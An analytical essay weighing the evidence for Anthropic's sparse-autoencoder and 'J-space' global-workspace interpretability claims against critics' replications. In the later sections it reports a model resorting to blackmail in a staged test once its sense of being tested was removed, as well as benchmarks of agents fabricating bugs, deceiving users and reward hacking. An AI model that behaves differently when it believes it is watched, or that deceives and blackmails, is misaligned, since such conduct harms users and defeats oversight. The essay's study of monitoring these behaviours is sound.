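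Casper accepted that Olah's team had been open about what remained to be done, but he still asked where the misconception came from. He thought it reasonable to expect researchers to write defensively when others might misuse their words, though he admitted this was an annoying request. He has a point about the first key result, because "Some features look interpretable" would have been harder to misuse than "Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models".

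Another reply was that only a laboratory could have run the main experiment. Outsiders can compare steering methods on open models, but in 2024 they couldn't train an autoencoder on a commercial model of this size. It was also unclear beforehand whether the method would work better or worse on a large model. These are good reasons to do the scaling experiment first, but they don't explain why the team left out steering baselines, which it could have run on the same model.

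### What later work showed about sparse autoencoders

One commenter said he would lean towards Casper's view if Anthropic made no significant progress on testing the method's robustness within a year. Anthropic's circuit tracing articles of March 2025 made progress on checking explanations, although they used transcoders. They don't answer Casper's question of whether the method beats simpler ones at a useful task.

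Other groups have compared sparse autoencoders with baselines. Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that simple linear probes were better at detecting harmful requests, and it then gave autoencoders a lower priority. Heap's and Korznikov's groups ran null baselines that also made the autoencoders' high scores less convincing. These results mostly concern small or medium-sized open models, so they don't prove that the features in Claude 3 Sonnet were meaningless.

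By 2026 few people were calling sparse autoencoders useless. In his commentary on Anthropic's workspace article, Nanda calls them "useful and great but somewhat limited and flawed". He thinks they are better at helping auditors come up with hypotheses about a model's odd behaviour than at confirming them. Casper's doubts about practical value have held up fairly well. His suspicion about motives is much harder to assess, and none of these results is evidence for or against it.

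### The workspace article's claims and tests

Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* in July 2026. It uses a tool called the Jacobian lens, which works on one layer of the model at a time. The researchers measured how a tiny change in the model's internal state at that layer changes its final state, both at the same word and at later ones, and averaged this over a thousand prompts to get a matrix, J. If *h* is the internal state and W is the matrix the model uses to turn its final state into words, then W × J × *h* gives a score for every word in the vocabulary (leaving out a rescaling step). The words with the highest scores are the ones that *h* generally makes the model more likely to say. Each word has a pattern, which is its row in W × J, and the J-space consists of states that can be built from a small number of these patterns.

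The team tested in several ways whether the model can report, control and reason with these patterns, and whether its more automatic abilities work without them:

- **Report.** Claude Sonnet 4.5 silently chose a sport, and the lens showed "Soccer". When the researchers swapped that pattern for "Rugby", Claude said rugby.
- **Control.** When they told it to think about citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, "orange" appeared in the lens, although the copied text didn't change.
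- **Reasoning.** Asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the model had "spider" in its J-space. After a swap to "ant", it answered 6 instead of 8.
- **Flexible use.** Swapping "France" for "China" changed its answers about the capital, language, continent and currency.
- **Selectivity.** After a swap from "Spanish" to "French", Claude named the wrong language for a Spanish passage but still continued it in fluent Spanish.

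The first test is the least surprising because, as the authors say, the lens was built to find patterns that lead to words. They therefore added a control, splitting the model's representation of each concept into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part accounted for only 6 to 7 per cent of the representation's variance, but swapping it put the new word among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for the remainder. This is strong evidence that the J-space matters for what the model reports.

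The authors state substantial limits. The lens can only name concepts that have a single token in the vocabulary. It lists concepts without showing how they relate, and at some points the words it produces make no sense. The authors chose the boundary between the workspace and the final layers partly after looking at the data. They don't know what lets a concept into the J-space, and they say they are not comfortable claiming that monitoring it is enough to catch a misaligned plan.

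### How the workspace claim grew

The article's title makes a stronger claim than its introduction. The title says that these patterns "form" a global workspace, a term from a theory of human consciousness. In the introduction, Gurnee and colleagues write that the J-space has many of the workspace's functions but only some of its architecture.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), the announcement on the company's main website, is mostly faithful to the article, and it spends several paragraphs on what the work doesn't show about consciousness. But in places it goes further than the article. It says readers can now make "a meaningful distinction" between the decisions Claude made deliberately and those that happened automatically. In the article, the authors say they can't predict in advance whether an arbitrary computation will use the J-space, and that for many practical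 tasks the line between flexible and automatic isn't clear.

Outsiders disagreed about how much to read into the work. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *No Space Like J-Space*, describes an area available for "what in humans we would call conscious reasoning". The law firm Paul, Weiss phrased the title of its podcast episode, *Finding a Precondition for Consciousness?*, as a question. Hugging Face's explanatory article, *J-Space*, says the work demonstrates neither the presence nor the absence of subjective experience, which is close to the authors' own position.

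The table follows two claims. The second is about an experiment in which the model had to copy a sentence without thinking about something, such as the Golden Gate Bridge.

| Where | Does Claude have a workspace? | Does it notice its own failures? |
|---|---|---|
| Article, detailed sections | No evidence of the separate specialist modules in the human theory | Perhaps, but the signs may come from the instruction and not from the failure |
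| Article, introduction | Many of the functions, some of the architecture | "damn" appears when the model fails to suppress a thought |
| Company announcement | The J-space plays a similar "workspace" role | "as though Claude is recognizing its own lapse" |
| Outside accounts | Possibly a precondition for consciousness (Paul, Weiss) | Something similar to error monitoring in people (Dehaene and Naccache) |

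The second claim rests on an experiment in which the researchers told the model not to think of something. Words beginning with "fail" appeared in the lens in 93 per cent of trials and "damn" in 82 per cent, compared with 17 and 30 per cent for the same model before it was trained to act as an assistant. But the forbidden concept appeared in nearly every trial, so there were almost no successes to compare with the failures. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the model reacts to its lapse or simply associates the instruction with failing. The researchers explain this clearly in the detailed section but leave it out of the introduction and the announcement.

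#### Training the model on its reflections

The announcement's claims about a new training method also grow stronger. The researchers trained Claude Haiku 4.5 only on what it would say if someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect on its principles. Its dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07 on one benchmark, where an agent had fabricated a software bug, and from 0.38 to 0.05 on another, where it had hidden instructions to deceive a user. According to Anthropic, the lens showed that this happened because words such as "honest" and "integrity" had entered the J-space.

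The researchers tested this by removing the patterns for such words from both models. On the first benchmark, the trained model went back up to 0.22 and the untrained one stayed at 0.25, so the improvement nearly vanished. On the second, the trained model rose to 0.23 and the untrained one to 0.48, which left a gap of 0.25, about three-quarters of the original 0.33. The explanation therefore covers only a fairly small part of the improvement on the second benchmark. The researchers write in the article that other changes must account for the rest, but they give only this explanation in the announcement.

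### How other researchers judged it

Butlin, Shiller and colleagues, the philosophers and cognitive scientists whom Anthropic invited to comment, separate three claims that the word "workspace" can cover. The weakest is that some of the model's representations are available for report and reasoning, and the commentators find strong evidence for it. The second is that these representations form one unified stream, with limited capacity and shared mechanisms. The commentators see signs of this but aren't convinced. The third is that the model has a workspace in the full sense of the theory, which would also require specialist modules that all receive the same broadcast. The commentators don't object to Anthropic's use of the term, but a reader who repeats it should say which of the three claims they mean.

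Nanda's commentary needs the same scrutiny as the company's claims. At the top, he says that his group replicated the "core claims" on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, but the detailed results are more mixed. Swapping concepts changed the model's reports weakly but in the right direction, controlling the J-space on request worked moderately well, and tests with foreign languages and misspelled words succeeded. The tests with poetry and arithmetic failed, which he attributes to possible mistakes by his group or to a weaker model. For facts that need two steps, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate step, so that test didn't show the model reasoning through both steps. He thinks the questions were too easy. The replication is good evidence that the lens finds something real in another company's model, but much weaker evidence that it finds step-by-step reasoning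 there.

Nanda also doubts one of the most quoted results. Sonnet 4.5 never resorted to blackmail in a staged scenario, but it sometimes did after the researchers removed patterns such as "fake" and "fictional" from its J-space. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model behaved well partly because it suspected a test. Nanda points out that removing the patterns also makes the model less likely to write those words, and that being unable to write "this looks fake" may itself change its behavior. He still expects some real effect.

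The harshest criticism came from the neuroscientist Erik Hoel, who argues in The Intrinsic Perspective's *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness* that a workspace theory reduced to reportability is scientifically trivial. This is a fair complaint about the definition, since the lens starts from reportability, but it is less fair to the experiments. The way the lens is built didn't guarantee that the same patterns would carry intermediate steps, or that removing them would leave fluent speech intact, and Butlin's group says this wasn't predictable.

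A claim can lose its qualifications when critics repeat it. According to the newsletter *Anthropic's global workvibes theory*, Hoel also objected that an older and simpler tool, the logit lens, already captures "much of the workspace-like structure". The quotation is accurate, but it omits the article's qualification that the logit lens does this somewhat less reliably, particularly in earlier layers. The article also reports that, on two-step questions, removing the new tool's patterns disturbed the model's output about twice as much as removing the logit lens's.

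### Interest and error

A lab's interest in a claim is a reason to check it, and the claim may turn out to be true or false. Anthropic had an obvious interest in a finding that makes Claude look remarkable, but the 59 per cent against 5 per cent is still good evidence. Andreessen Horowitz's memo, on the other hand, contained a plain error that wasn't in Anthropic's article. To show that a lab is wrong, a critic has to find a missing baseline, an alternative explanation or a number that doesn't fit, because the lab's interest alone doesn't prove an error.

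Critics and commentators have interests too. Hoel had been arguing for years that workspace theories reduce to something trivial. Dehaene discloses that he used Claude Opus 4.8 to help with the first draft of his commentary on Claude. These facts don't settle whether their arguments are right, but they help a reader decide where to check more closely.

Disclosure helps as well. Nanda opened his LessWrong post, *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, by saying that Anthropic had asked him to write it. An article also deserves some credit for reporting results that count against its own method. The workspace article includes a test in which an automated auditor used the lens, and Nanda notes that it did much worse at spotting language switching and reward hacking (getting a high score by cheating).

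### What the laboratory doesn't publish

Readers can compare versions of a claim only if the lab published it. Anthropic says it decides case by case what to release and has a review for hazardous information. There are good reasons to be selective. Details of how a model represents dangerous chemistry could help people who want to cause harm, and some findings would help competitors build stronger models faster. But selective release also means that readers don't know what share of its findings the company publishes, or whether it withheld a finding because it was dangerous, embarrassing, or dull.

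Selective reporting can make weak results look strong. Suppose a team tries 20 ideas, none of which works, and writes up any that passes the usual 5 per cent threshold. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. Very large effects are much less vulnerable, because a gap like 59 per cent against 5 per cent over many trials is very unlikely to be luck. Small differences, single examples and results on one benchmark deserve distrust when you don't know what else the team tried.

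Missing results are harder to handle than weak ones. If Anthropic has published no case in which the lens overlooked a harmful plan, the lens may be reliable, nobody may have looked, or the review may have stopped the report. A reader shouldn't count the lack of published cases as evidence of safety. It helps when authors say roughly what share of their attempts failed, as the circuit tracing team did.
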